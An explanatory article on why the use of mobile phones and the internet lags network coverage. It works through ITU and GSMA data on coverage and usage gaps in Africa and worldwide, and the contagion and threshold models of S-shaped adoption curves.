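# Why the use of a technology lags what it can do: mobile phones, the internet and access to AI

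## The steps between what a technology can do and who uses it

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time. After engineers build something that works and firms start selling it in some places, it usually takes years or decades for most people to use it, if most ever do. Mobile phones and the internet are the best-documented recent cases, because operators, governments and survey teams have counted networks, phones and users across most of the world. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the newest case. AI chatbots reached a mass public in late 2022, and forecasts of how they will spread are often based on the history of the phone.

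The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that in 2026 about 97% of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G network and 76%, or 6.3 billion people, use the internet (ITU, 2026). At least one person in five therefore lives within reach of a network but does not use the internet. ITU puts internet use at 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones.

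### A chain of steps

People say that someone "has access to" a technology when they mean any of several things. It helps to separate them, in the order in which a person meets them:

- Capability is what the best available version of a technology can do, whoever uses it.
- Availability is whether anyone offers the technology in a given country at all.
- Coverage is the share of people who live within reach of a mobile broadband signal, meaning 3G or better.
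- Ownership is whether a person has a device that can use the service.
- Use is whether the person goes online at all.
- Intensity of use is how much, and for how many purposes, a user uses it.

Coverage is the step that readers most often mistake for use. ITU (2025) defines it as the percentage of inhabitants within reach of a signal "regardless of whether they use the service". Coverage can also lag far behind what the technology can do. 5G, the fastest kind of mobile network in general use, reaches 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income countries, by ITU's 2026 estimates. Among subscribers, data use also differs. An average mobile broadband subscription carries 20 GB a month in high-income countries and 3.4 GB in low-income ones. That sixfold difference probably understates how much more people in high-income countries do with their phones, since ITU counts the data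 phones use over home Wi-Fi as fixed broadband traffic.

The most widely quoted breakdown of people who are offline comes from GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. The coverage gap is the share of the population that lives outside mobile broadband coverage, and the usage gap is the share that lives within coverage but does not use mobile internet. According to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), the coverage gap at the end of 2024 was 4% of the world's population (300 million people), the usage gap was 38% (3.1 billion), and the remaining 58% used mobile internet.

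Shares that add up are convenient for a chart, but they hide the order of the steps. Multiplying shows it better:

share of people who use a service = c × d × o × s

Here c is the share of people within coverage, d is the share of those people who own a suitable device, o is the share of those owners who go online, and s is the share of those internet users who use the service. Each of d, o and s is a conditional use rate, the share of people at one step who go on to the next. Multiplying adjacent rates combines their steps, so d × o is the share of people within coverage who go online on their own device.

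Take an invented country with 95% coverage, where 60% of people within coverage own a suitable phone, 80% of those owners go online and 25% of those internet users use a chatbot. The product is 11.4%. A report on that country's networks would describe near-universal access, and a report on its internet users would describe a chatbot with a quarter of the market. Both would be right, and about one person in nine would be using the thing. (How large s is for AI, country by country, is a question for a later section.)

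Because the factors multiply, raising any one of them by a tenth raises the final share by a tenth. But some factors can rise further than others. Coverage of 97% can rise by a factor of only 1.03, while a conditional use rate of 30% could in principle more than triple.

People can skip the ownership step by borrowing a phone, so a fuller expression for internet use is c × [d × o + (1 − d) × b], where b is the share of people within coverage but without a suitable device of their own who go online on someone else's. GSMA estimates that 710 million people, 9% of the world's population, used mobile internet in 2024 only on a device that was not mainly theirs.

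### Africa at the end of 2025

The difference between the coverage gap and the usage gap is largest in Africa. At the end of 2025, mobile broadband networks covered 92% of the continent's people and 28% used mobile internet on their own device, leaving a usage gap of 64%, according to the GSMA figures in Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. Camara's *Fracture numérique* reports a GSMA figure of 66% for own-device use in the rest of the world.

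The use rate among people with coverage is 28 ÷ 92, or about 30%. If operators extended coverage to everyone and this rate stayed the same, overall use would rise from 28% to about 30%, a gain of roughly 2 points. If coverage stayed at 92% and the rate doubled to about 61%, overall use would reach 56%, a gain of 28 points.

This arithmetic shows the relative size of the two gains, but it is not a forecast of either and doesn't show what doubling the rate would cost. The 2 points are probably too high an estimate, because GSMA describes the communities still without coverage as mostly rural, poor and sparsely populated, and people there would probably go online at a lower rate than people who already have a signal.

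The table shows the same calculation for each part of the continent. The figures for use and the usage gap come from Baburajan K (2026), in *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026*. Coverage is the sum of the two, and the last two columns come from division.

| Region | Within coverage | Use on own device | Usage gap | Conditional use rate | Gain from full coverage at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
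| Northern Africa | 98% | 42% | 56% | 43% | 1 point |
| Western Africa | 93% | 30% | 63% | 32% | 2 points |
| Southern Africa | 94% | 28% | 66% | 30% | 2 points |
| Eastern Africa | 94% | 22% | 72% | 23% | 1 point |
| Central Africa | 76% | 15% | 61% | 20% | 5 points |

Central Africa has by far the worst coverage on the continent, and extending networks would raise internet use more there than anywhere else. But full coverage would add only 5 percentage points if the same share of people within coverage went online, whereas doubling that share would add 15. The table also shows that the usage gap can be a misleading measure. Central Africa's gap is slightly smaller than Western Africa's, but only because fewer people there have coverage. Only one in five people within coverage in Central Africa goes online, compared with almost one in three in Western Africa.

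Comparisons over time have the same flaw. In Africa, the conditional use rate rose from 24% in 2015 to 30% in 2025, as coverage went from 59% to 92% and use from 14% to 28%. Yet the usage gap given by Baburajan K widened from 45% to 64%, because coverage rose by more percentage points than use.

One more figure lets the chain be split at ownership. About 70% of the Africans in the usage gap own no mobile device, Baburajan K reports. That is about 45% of the whole population, and it leaves 19% who have a signal and a device but do not use mobile internet on it. The chain for the continent is then:

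92% within coverage × 51% of those who own a device × 59% of those owners who go online = 28%

If everyone who now owns a device went online, use would reach 47%. If everyone within coverage owned a device and 59% of them went online, the same share of owners as today, use would reach about 55%. By this estimate, lack of ownership is a slightly larger obstacle than owners not going online, and removing either one alone would leave close to half the continent offline.

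"Mobile device" includes basic phones that cannot open a web page, so the share of people with a suitable device is lower than 51%, and the share of suitable-device owners who go online is higher than 59%. GSMA also divides by the total population, including small children, who make up a fair number of the people without a phone because the continent's population is very young. No plausible policy would bring the conditional use rate to 100%.

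GSMA also has an interest in this result. Its members build and run the networks, and a usage gap eight times the size of the coverage gap moves attention away from what operators have not built and towards handset prices and skills. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) provides a check on how far the conclusion depends on GSMA's figures. It puts internet use in Africa in 2025 at 36%, compared with GSMA's 28%. The difference would be wider if both estimates covered the same countries, because ITU counts North Africa, where use is highest, in its Arab States region. With ITU's 36%, the conditional use rate becomes 39% and full coverage adds 3 points instead of 2.

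Coverage is harder to check, because ITU and GSMA both take their figures largely from operators and national regulators. A GSMA report of June 2026 put coverage in Africa at 91%, according to WeeTracker's *Mobile Coverage Reaches 91% Of Africans Yet 1 Billion Remain Offline* (2026), but a one-point difference would not affect the conclusion here. If operators had badly overstated their reach and only 70% of Africans had a usable signal, the conditional use rate would be 40%, and full coverage would add 12 points. That is much more than 2 points, but still less than half the gain from doubling the rate.

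### Why the published counts differ

ITU counts 6.3 billion internet users in 2026. GSMA counts 4.8 billion mobile internet users at the end of 2025, according to iefimerida's *Στα 4,8 δισ. οι χρήστες του ίντερνετ στο κινητό παγκοσμίως* (2026). The difference is 1.5 billion people, and only a little of it comes from the different dates.

Most of the rest comes from differences in definition. GSMA's headline figure includes only people who use mobile internet, over 3G or better, on a device that they own or mainly use. ITU's figure includes anyone who uses the internet on any device, so it also covers a clerk who goes online only at an office computer or a girl who goes online only on her brother's phone. Adding the 710 million people who used mobile internet on someone else's device in 2024 to the 4.7 billion who used their own brings GSMA's count to 5.4 billion, close to ITU's first estimate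 of 5.5 billion for that year.

So, despite its name, GSMA's 2024 usage gap of 3.1 billion people includes some who were online that year on a borrowed phone. Taking out all 710 million would leave about 2.4 billion. *Στα 4,8 δισ. οι χρήστες mobile internet* (Kornaraki, 2026) has the same problem. It gives about 3.4 billion people as not using mobile internet, which is the world's population minus the 4.8 billion with a device of their own. ITU counts 2 billion people offline in 2026.

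The number of subscriptions differs from the number of users. In 2025 the world had around 3 billion 5G subscriptions, about a third of all mobile broadband subscriptions, according to ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025). That implies about 9 billion mobile broadband subscriptions, compared with 6 billion internet users. One person may have two SIM cards and a connected tablet, while a family of five may share a single line. There can therefore be 100 subscriptions per 100 people even when a large part of the population has none. GSMA confusingly calls people who use their own device "subscribers", although it counts each of them once.

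Age limits make some published percentages impossible to divide by each other. ITU reports that 84% of people own a mobile phone, but that is 84% of people aged 10 and over. Its internet figures use the whole population as their base, as ITU (2024) sets out, even though household surveys seldom ask about children under five. The mismatch matters most where families are large. In low-income countries 57% of people aged 10 and over own a phone and 32% of all people use the internet, which looks like a conversion rate of 56%. If three in ten people in such a country were under 10, owners would be only 40% of everyone, and the rate would be 80%. (Borrowed phones would bring it down again.)

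Relatively few countries run household surveys on internet use, mainly because of the cost, and the results can take two years or more to appear, according to ITU. Where data are missing, ITU estimates internet use with a statistical model based on mobile broadband subscriptions, the affordability of services, national income per head and other indicators. For the current year it "nowcasts", projecting each country forward from its own growth and that of countries at a similar level. GSMA combines modelling with face-to-face surveys, which it ran in 30 low- and middle-income countries between 2017 and 2024, 15 of them in 2024. ITU has not always worked independently of GSMA, which ITU (2023) listed among the sources it used to obtain or check its estimates. Later editions name the Gallup World Poll instead.

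ITU's model used income to fill in missing values for internet use, so a finding that internet use rises with income across poor countries may partly reflect the model. Evidence from surveys of individual people does not have this problem.

### A nine-point jump in low-income countries

ITU's 2025 edition put internet use in low-income countries at 23%, and its 2026 edition puts it at 32%. Very little of that two-fifths increase is likely to be real growth in the share of people online, which has been hardest to achieve in these countries.

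ITU re-estimates past years in every edition as new data arrive, and the changes can be large. In the 2025 edition, it raised its figure for world internet users in 2024 from 5.5 billion to 5.8 billion. Comparing the old 2024 figure with the 2025 figure of 6 billion gives an increase of 500 million users, about double the increase of just over 240 million that ITU reported.

For low-income countries, other figures limit how much each explanation can contribute. ITU put annual growth in 2025 at 7.4% in the least developed countries, a United Nations category that overlaps heavily with the low-income group. At that pace, 23% becomes a little under 25%, so real growth accounts for about 2 of the 9 points.

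The membership of the low-income group might have changed, since ITU uses the World Bank's income classification, which is updated every July. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* reports that six countries moved up in July 2026, but only Togo left the low-income group, according to GetMarks' *World Bank Releases FY2026–27*, a summary for exam candidates. Togo has about 10 million people and the group has more than 600 million, so Togo's departure would have raised the group's average by less than half a percentage point even if nobody in Togo had been online.

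Ethiopia, with over 130 million people, could have made a real difference, but it was outside the group in both ITU editions if each used the list in force when it came out. The World Bank left Ethiopia temporarily unclassified in July 2025, according to a note in Trinity College Dublin's *World Bank Group Classified Low and Lower-Middle Income Countries FY 26*, and the country still has no income group in ACPE's *World Bank List of Economies July 2026* (2026).

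That leaves around 7 points of revision. This split is an inference, because ITU's announcement of the 2026 edition gives a revised 2025 figure for the world but not for low-income countries. Other numbers are consistent with it. Seven points of this group is about 45 million people, well within the roughly 100 million that ITU added to its world total for 2025. Phone ownership in low-income countries rose only 4 points between the editions, from the 53% quoted in Creamer Media's *Global number of internet users increases but the digital divide remains* (2026) to 57%, and part of that rise may be revision too.

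The urban and rural figures are the clearest sign that the two editions can't be compared directly. The 2025 edition had 85% of urban residents and 58% of rural residents online; the 2026 edition has 82% and 63%. A large drop in urban use is very unlikely in a year when world use rose, so ITU must have either re-estimated both groups or changed how it defines urban and rural. The 32% is usable as the current estimate of internet use in low-income countries, but a growth rate for those countries has to come from two years within the same edition.

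## How mobile phones, smartphones and the internet spread across countries

A revision of seven points can be much larger than one year's growth, but it hardly changes the thirty-year trend. Rich countries adopted each technology first, and in poor countries basic mobile phones were far more widely used than the internet.

### From first demonstration to mass use

Motorola engineers made the first public call on a handheld mobile phone in New York in 1973. The company put a handset on sale ten years later, in 1983, for almost $4,000. Subscriptions in the United States passed 10 for every 100 people in 1995 and 50 in 2003. The phone therefore took 30 years from the first call to reach roughly half the population of the country where it was invented.

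The public internet has no single launch date. American researchers first linked distant computers in 1969, on a military-funded network called Arpanet. A few companies began selling dial-up access to the public around 1989. Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, according to Our World in Data's *The Internet's history has just begun*. Our World in Data's *6 in 10 people in the world regularly use the Internet* reports that about 30% of the world's people were online in 2010 and 60% in 2020.

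In 1992, IBM demonstrated a touch-screen phone that could send email. It sold the phone from 1994 as the Simon, but few people bought it. Smartphones became widely used only after Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and the first Android phone followed in 2008. GSMA estimates that by the end of 2024, 4.4 billion people, or 54% of the world's population, were using the internet on their own smartphone.

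The smartphone took 30 years to reach half the world, counting from IBM's Simon, or 17 counting from the iPhone. Claims that each new technology spreads faster than the last often depend on which starting date is chosen. Smartphones also had an advantage over the first mobile phones, because operators had already built masts, shops and billing systems for ordinary phones.

### When countries passed 10%, 50% and 90%

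The table gives the year in which internet use passed each threshold in six countries.

| Country | Passed 10% | Passed 50% | Passed 90% | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1996 | 2002 | about 2020 | 93% |
| South Korea | 1999 | 2001 | 2016 | over 95% |
| China | 2006 | 2015 | not yet | 78% (2025) |
| India | about 2011 | early 2020s | not yet | about 70% (2025) |
| Nigeria | 2010 | not by 2023 | not yet | 39% (2023) |
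| Ethiopia | 2015 | not by 2021 | not yet | 17% (2021) |

The latest figures for the United States and China come from the Council on Foreign Relations. The rows for Nigeria and Ethiopia use the annual series in StatHub's *Nigeria Technology Statistics* and *Ethiopia Technology Statistics*.

Internet use reached 10% of the population in Ethiopia nineteen years after it did in the United States. Use did not always grow faster in countries that started later. South Korea went from 10% to 50% in two years and the United States in six, while Nigeria took thirteen years to go from 11.5% to 39%. In Ethiopia, use was about 0.1% in 2003, according to the World Bank series in FRED's *Internet users for Ethiopia*, and 1.1% in 2011. It rose to 13.9% in 2015, then by less than 3 percentage points over the next six years.

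Even in the richest countries, adoption was slow to rise from 50% to 90%. It took about 15 years in South Korea and about 18 in the United States.

Internet adoption can speed up suddenly after a slow start, as it did in India. Internet use there rose from about 15% in 2015 to about 70% in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *India went from 15% to 70% Internet access in a decade*. Nearly all of the increase came after 2018, when roughly one Indian in five was online. Use then grew by about 7 percentage points a year, compared with a little over 2 points a year in Nigeria between 2018 and 2023. The surge followed a price war that a new low-cost operator started in 2016.

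Internet use in India has risen, but how far is less certain. The Council on Foreign Relations puts Indian use at nearly 60%, not 70%. GSMA puts 690 million Indians, close to half the population, in the usage gap for 2024. Household surveys support the larger rise, but they count a home as connected even if only one person in it has a phone with data. Data For India's *Going online* reports that 2% of Indian homes had internet access in 2009, nearly three in ten in 2014 and about eight in ten in 2023.

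The African dates are also uncertain. Nigeria's series rises by 1.5 to 2 percentage points every year from 2014 to 2019, and repeated surveys seldom produce such a smooth line. Much of the series probably comes from a statistical model rather than surveys. Nigeria could have passed 10% a year or two earlier or later than the table shows, but no plausible error would bring it level with India.

### The plain phone went first

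In 2000 Nigeria had one telephone subscription, fixed or mobile, for every 200 people, according to IndexMundi's *Telephone lines and cellular subscribers per 100 population*. Operators launched digital mobile service (GSM) the following year. Intelpoint's *Trends of GSM subscribers in Nigeria (2000-2024)* reports that they had 20 million subscribers by 2005 and more than 80 million by 2010. That is about 14 subscriptions per 100 people in 2005, when the population was roughly 140 million, and about 50 per 100 in 2010, when it was roughly 160 million.

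Mobile subscriptions in Nigeria rose from a little over 10 per 100 people to about 50 in five years. Internet use was at a similar starting level in 2010 and had still not reached 50% thirteen years later. Measuring both from the same level removes the phone's head start, and mobile phones still spread at least twice as fast.

Mobile phones also spread before internet use in India and Ethiopia. India had 75 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2015, but only about 15% of its people were online, according to Our World in Data (2026). Ethiopia's latest figures are 57 subscriptions per 100 people and 17% of people online.

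Subscription counts overstate how many people have a mobile phone, since many people hold more than one subscription. Nigeria's count fell from 98 per 100 people in 2023 to 71 in 2024, according to FRED's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Nigeria*. More than a quarter of the country's phone users can't have given up their phones in a year, so the drop almost certainly comes from a change in which SIM cards count as active. If so, the earlier figures were too high as well. Even if a third of Nigeria's subscriptions in 2010 were duplicates, about a third of Nigerians would have had a phone that year, compared with the 11.5% who were online.

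Ownership surveys avoid the problem, but they began late. ITU published its first worldwide estimate in 2022, as The Star's *Three-quarters of people over 10 own a mobile phone* (2022) reported. It estimated that 73% of people aged 10 and over owned a mobile phone, with 95% in wealthy countries and 49% in low-income ones. ITU's *More than three-quarters of the world's population own a mobile phone* (2023) put the next year's figure at 78%. That is a large rise in one year for a device most people already had, and some of it may reflect better data.

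### Ownership and use in 2026

ITU estimates that 84% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone in 2026. The share is above 95% in high-income countries and 57% in low-income ones. ITU also estimates that 76% of all people use the internet, which leaves 2 billion offline, about 100 million fewer than its revised figure for 2025.

Worldwide, mobile phone ownership is 8 percentage points higher than internet use, compared with 11 points higher in 2023. Because the two figures have different age limits, the difference is only a rough measure of how many people have a phone but no internet, though it does show where phone ownership has spread further than internet use. The difference is small in Europe, the Americas and the former Soviet states, according to ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025). It is 4 points in Asia and the Pacific, 14 in the Arab States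 and 30 in Africa, where 66% own a phone and 36% are online.

The gap between phone ownership and internet use is shrinking in every region because internet use is growing faster. In much of the world, people who now come online already own a phone, and they switch to a different kind or start using theirs differently. In Africa, many people would still need to get a first phone.

### Feature phones, smartphones and faster networks

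A basic phone makes calls and sends texts. A feature phone, which has buttons and a small screen, adds a simple browser and a few built-in apps. Both can make calls over the 2G networks that operators built in the 1990s and 2000s, but a smartphone is of little use without a data connection.

In 2024, 24% of Africa's population owned a smartphone, compared with 56% worldwide, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. ITU's figure of 66% for ownership of any mobile phone in Africa excludes children under 10, who make up nearly three in ten Africans. If they are counted as not owning phones, a little under half the population has one. By this rough estimate, about half of African phone owners have a smartphone, compared with about four in five worldwide.

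Many Africans who use mobile internet do so on older devices. Baburajan K reports that in 2015, 40% of the continent's mobile internet users had feature phones, 54% had 3G smartphones and 6% had 4G smartphones. By 2025, 45% had 4G smartphones, 7% had 5G smartphones and the other 48% had 3G smartphones or feature phones. In Central Africa, about a third of users still have feature phones.

Operators extended 4G coverage from 7% of Africans in 2015 to 83% in 2025. But only 28% of Africans use mobile internet, and 52% of those users, or only about 15% of the population, go online on a 4G or 5G smartphone of their own. More than four in five Africans within reach of a 4G network therefore do not go online this way. Worldwide, 4G coverage rose from 44% of people in 2015 to 90% in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Nine in ten people in the world*, and more than 80% of mobile internet users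 now have a 4G or 5G smartphone.

Upgrades spread much faster than first adoption. About five years after operators launched 5G, 1.5 billion people were using a 5G smartphone, nearly a third of everyone who uses mobile internet. Most of them were replacing a phone they would have replaced anyway, on a contract they already had. According to GSMA, about 250 million people began using a smartphone to go online in 2024, while only about 200 million began using mobile internet at all, so at least 50 million of the new smartphone users must have upgraded from a feature phone.

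### The coverage gap and the usage gap since 2015

GSMA's estimates show both gaps year by year. The number of people added each year is calculated by subtraction, except in the last row.

| Year | Users | Added in the year | Use | Usage gap | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.45 billion | – | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| 2016 | 2.85 billion | 400 million | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| 2017 | 3.28 billion | 430 million | 43% | 46% | 11% |
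| 2018 | 3.55 billion | 270 million | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| 2019 | 3.79 billion | 240 million | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| 2020 | 4.04 billion | 250 million | 51% | 43% | 6% |
| 2021 | 4.23 billion | 190 million | 53% | 41% | 6% |
| 2022 | 4.38 billion | 150 million | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| 2023 | 4.53 billion | 150 million | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| 2024 | 4.72 billion | 190 million | 58% | 38% | 4% |
| 2025 | 4.8 billion | 160 million | 59% | about 38% | about 3% |

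The 2025 row comes from GSMA's 2026 edition, which seems to have lowered the 2024 figure slightly, since 4.72 billion plus 160 million would round to 4.9 billion.

Operators cut the coverage gap from 1.38 billion people in 2015 to 300 million in 2024. The usage gap fell by 10 percentage points over the same period, but the world's population grew, so the number of people in the usage gap fell only from about 3.6 billion to 3.1 billion.

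The two gaps are tied together. Suppose an operator puts up the first 3G mast in a district of 1,000 people. The day before, all 1,000 are in the coverage gap. The day after, all 1,000 are in the usage gap, though nothing about their lives has changed. If 200 of them go online over the next two years, the usage gap is still 800 people larger than it was before the mast. As a rule:

change in usage gap = change in coverage − change in use

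with everything in percentage points. Worldwide, coverage rose by 15 points between 2015 and 2024 and use by 25, so the usage gap narrowed by 10. The same rule accounts for the widening in Africa. Coverage there rose by 32 points over those nine years, as the coverage gap fell from 41% to 9%, and use by about 13, which added 19 points to the usage gap.

The usage gap can therefore widen without making anyone worse off, because networks are expanding quickly. In Africa, excluding its Mediterranean countries, the coverage gap fell from about 50% in 2014 to 25% in 2019, according to GSMA figures in allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). Coverage grew by about 5 percentage points a year, much faster than use.

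Expanding coverage can add people to the usage gap only while some remain outside coverage. In Africa, the gap seems to have stopped growing. Between 2024 and 2025, coverage and use each rose by about one percentage point, and the gap stayed at 64%. Because 8% of Africans still lack coverage, new masts can add at most 8 points to the gap. From now on, the gap will mostly depend on how many people go online.

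The regions are at different stages, as GSMA's estimates for 2024 show. The last column divides use by coverage.

| Region | Use | Usage gap | Coverage gap | Conditional use rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 81% | 18% | 1% | 82% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 77% | 22% | 1% | 78% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 76% | 23% | 1% | 77% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 63% | 32% | 5% | 66% |
| South Asia | 46% | 50% | 4% | 48% |
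| Middle East and North Africa | 46% | 51% | 3% | 47% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 25% | 65% | 10% | 28% |

In South Asia, coverage barely changed between 2022 and 2024, so growth in use reduced the usage gap point for point, from 54% to 50%. Over the same two years, Sub-Saharan Africa gained 6 points of coverage but only 2 points of use, and its usage gap grew from 61% to 65%. South Asia added users about twice as fast, but the gaps moved in opposite directions mainly because network coverage expanded in Sub-Saharan Africa.

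The usage gap in North America is 18%, a benchmark for how small it gets in a rich region. The gap includes about 60 million people in the United States, among them small children and people who go online only at a computer. Use in Sub-Saharan Africa is 25% across the whole population but 42% among adults, because nearly half of the region's people are under 18.

GSMA expects the usage gap in Sub-Saharan Africa to take more than 30 years to close if recent trends continue. If use kept rising by one percentage point a year, as it did in 2023 and 2024, it would reach only 55% after 30 years. However, linear projections are poor predictors of how technologies spread, as India's seven-year surge shows.

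### The slowdown of 2025

About 160 million people began using mobile internet on their own device in 2025, down from 190 million in 2024, according to GSMA (2026). GSMA first published a figure of 200 million for 2024, but the 190 million is the right comparison because it comes from the same edition as the 2025 figure.

Growth in 2025 was not unusual in the longer series. It was slower in both 2022 and 2023, when about 150 million people came online each year, and partly recovered in 2024. The big slowdown came between 2017, when 430 million people came online, and 2022. During those years operators were still extending coverage, and well over 3 billion people within coverage had yet to go online, so neither coverage nor potential users were running out.

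ITU's figures do not show a slowdown. ITU (2025) reported that growth in the number of internet users had picked up in 2025, to 3.3% from 2.9%, and its revised total for that year grew by a further 200 million in 2026. ITU and GSMA differ partly because they count different groups of people. ITU's nowcasts would also tend to miss a sudden change in the growth rate. GSMA's yearly additions are small differences between large estimates that it revises in every edition. A fall of 30 million in those additions is well under 1% of all users, too little to settle whether growth weakened.

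When GSMA reported the slowdown, it also asked chip makers for cheaper components for entry-level handsets. It blames a sharp rise in memory prices for making phones more expensive, but that rise began only in late 2025, so it can explain little of that year's slowdown. Any effect will show in the 2026 figures.

In the least developed countries, the number of people who started using mobile internet stayed at about 20 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and 25% of the population was online by the end of that period. In other low- and middle-income countries, excluding landlocked countries and small islands, the yearly number rose from 100 million in 2022 to 150 million in 2024, and use reached 60%.

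## Why adoption follows an S-shaped curve and where it levels off

Countries adopted phones and the internet at very different rates, but adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again. A chart of the share of adopters over time therefore looks like a stretched S.

Economists have two main explanations for this shape. In the contagion model, people hold back because they don't know enough about a technology, and they learn about it from those who have it. In the threshold model, people already know enough, but each waits until the price falls to what they are willing to pay.

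### Learning from earlier adopters

The economics of diffusion began with corn. American seed companies started selling hybrid seed, which they bred by crossing inbred lines of corn, on a large scale in the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a curve called the logistic to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each state and crop-reporting district:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

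Here F(t) is the share that has adopted by time t, K is the ceiling at which the curve levels off, b is the slope, and m is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling. Adoption takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of its ceiling if b = 1, and eight years if b = 0.5.

Parts of Iowa planted 10% of their corn land with hybrid seed in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. Southern farmers adopted hybrids later partly because suitable seed reached them later. Griliches (1960) explains in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the most profit, and good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s.

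The logistic summarises such histories in three numbers but does not explain them. The economist Edwin Mansfield offered an explanation in 1961, which David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, sets out. Suppose people meet at random and news of a technology passes by word of mouth. A meeting can win a new adopter only if one person has adopted and the other has not, and the chance of that is proportional to F × (1 − F). So

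dF/dt = bF(1 − F)

and solving this equation gives the logistic with a ceiling of 100%. Growth is slow at first because there are few adopters to learn from, slow at the end because few people are left to persuade, and fastest at 50%.

If F is zero, though, this equation keeps it at zero forever. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass added people who adopt without copying anyone, perhaps because they saw an advertisement:

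dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

In the Bass model, p is the rate at which non-adopters take up the technology on their own, and q is the strength of imitation. Take p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, with time in years. At the start, people adopt at a rate of 1% of the population a year. Once a quarter of the population has adopted, each remaining non-adopter's yearly rate is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.11, and ten-elevenths of that is imitation. New adoption peaks at

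ln(q/p) / (p + q) = ln(40) / 0.41 ≈ 9 years

when 49% of people have adopted and another 10.5% of the population is joining each year. After 15 years the share is 92%. With no imitation at all (q = 0), only about 9% would have adopted after nine years. Doubling p, say with more advertising, would bring the peak forward to about year 7, and doubling q would bring it forward to between years 5 and 6.

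Iowa farmers behaved as if they were learning about hybrid seed. Griliches reports that almost none planted it on all their corn land the first time they tried it, and that first-time users planted a larger share only late in its spread, when they could have seen years of their neighbours' harvests.

### Buying when the price falls far enough

David built the threshold model to explain a different farm technology, the horse-drawn reaper of the 1840s and 1850s. A reaper saved harvest wages but cost the same whether a farm was large or small, so it paid only on farms with enough grain to cut. Even a farmer who knew all about reapers in 1840 could be right not to buy one. Large farms bought first, and smaller ones followed as reapers became cheaper relative to hired labour and as the manufacturer, McCormick, improved the design.

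For phones, income can take the place of farm size. Suppose a person will spend up to a share θ of one month's income on a handset. That person buys if θ × income is at least the price, which means that income must be at least price/θ. Incomes in many countries are roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of income follows a bell curve, here with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of people whose income is high enough is then

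share who can buy = 1 − Φ((ln(price/θ) − μ)/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

Take an invented population with a median monthly income of $150 (so μ = ln 150), σ = 0.8 and θ = 20%.

| Handset price | Monthly income needed | Standard deviations from the median | Share who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $400 | 1.23 above | 11% |
| $54 | $270 | 0.73 above | 23% |
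| $30 | $150 | 0 | 50% |
| $20 | $100 | 0.51 below | 69% |

Cutting the price from $80 to $54 brings in 12% of the population, and a slightly smaller cut, from $54 to $30, brings in 27%. If the price falls by the same percentage every year, the income needed moves steadily down through the bell curve, passing a few rich people, then the many people in the middle, then a few very poor people. The share of people who have adopted the technology therefore follows an S-shaped curve, even without people learning from each other.

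The model can also run backwards. If the price rose from $54 to $80, the share who could buy would fall from 23% to 11%. Use would fall more slowly than that, because people who already had a phone would keep it until it broke. (Actual handset prices come in a later section.)

### The same curve from two causes

The table compares a logistic curve with a slope of 0.4 to the threshold model for the invented population, in which the handset price falls by 17% a year.

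| Year | Adopted, contagion model | Handset price | Adopted, threshold model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | $163 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 8.3% | $93 | 7.9% |
| 6 | 23.1% | $53 | 24.0% |
| 9 | 50.0% | $30 | 50.0% |
| 12 | 76.9% | $17 | 76.0% |
| 15 | 91.7% | $10 | 92.1% |

The two never differ by more than about one percentage point, which is less than the error in most surveys. David shows that they match exactly with a slightly different income distribution, and calls most of the rival models "observationally equivalent". Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, also list a model of herd behaviour, where people copy a choice because others made it, and one in which a technology gains social acceptance as it spreads.

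The causes of the S-shape matter when a government tries to change the curve. Suppose it steps in at year 6, when about 24% of people have a phone. If the contagion model is right, demonstrations and advertising will speed up adoption, and so will giving phones away, because other people learn from each new owner. Raising the share to 50% at once would put the country about three years ahead of schedule, but adoption would still level off at the same share. If the threshold model is right, demonstrations will have no effect, but a subsidy that cuts the price from $53 to $30 will raise the share to 50% immediately. If the price then stops falling, adoption will stay at 50% unless incomes rise.

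David uses the threshold model to question programmes whose main remedy is information. *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* (Griliches, 1998) calls the choice between a learning process and an equilibrium one "largely a semantic issue", although Griliches also admits to having been "not entirely happy" with a curve driven only by time. Griliches is right if the aim is to summarise a curve, but a ministry choosing between a subsidy and an information campaign needs to know which process produced it.

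Hybrid corn yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so farmers on good land gained more bushels per acre, and they adopted it faster. The bigger gain could have convinced doubters sooner or made the seed worth its price on more farms, and the adoption rates don't show which. Comparing farmers by education and living standards doesn't help either, because poor farmers were mostly on poor corn land. David adds that hybrid seed needed fertiliser, more water, weed control and enough cash to buy new seed after a failed harvest, so a well-informed farmer could sensibly refuse it.

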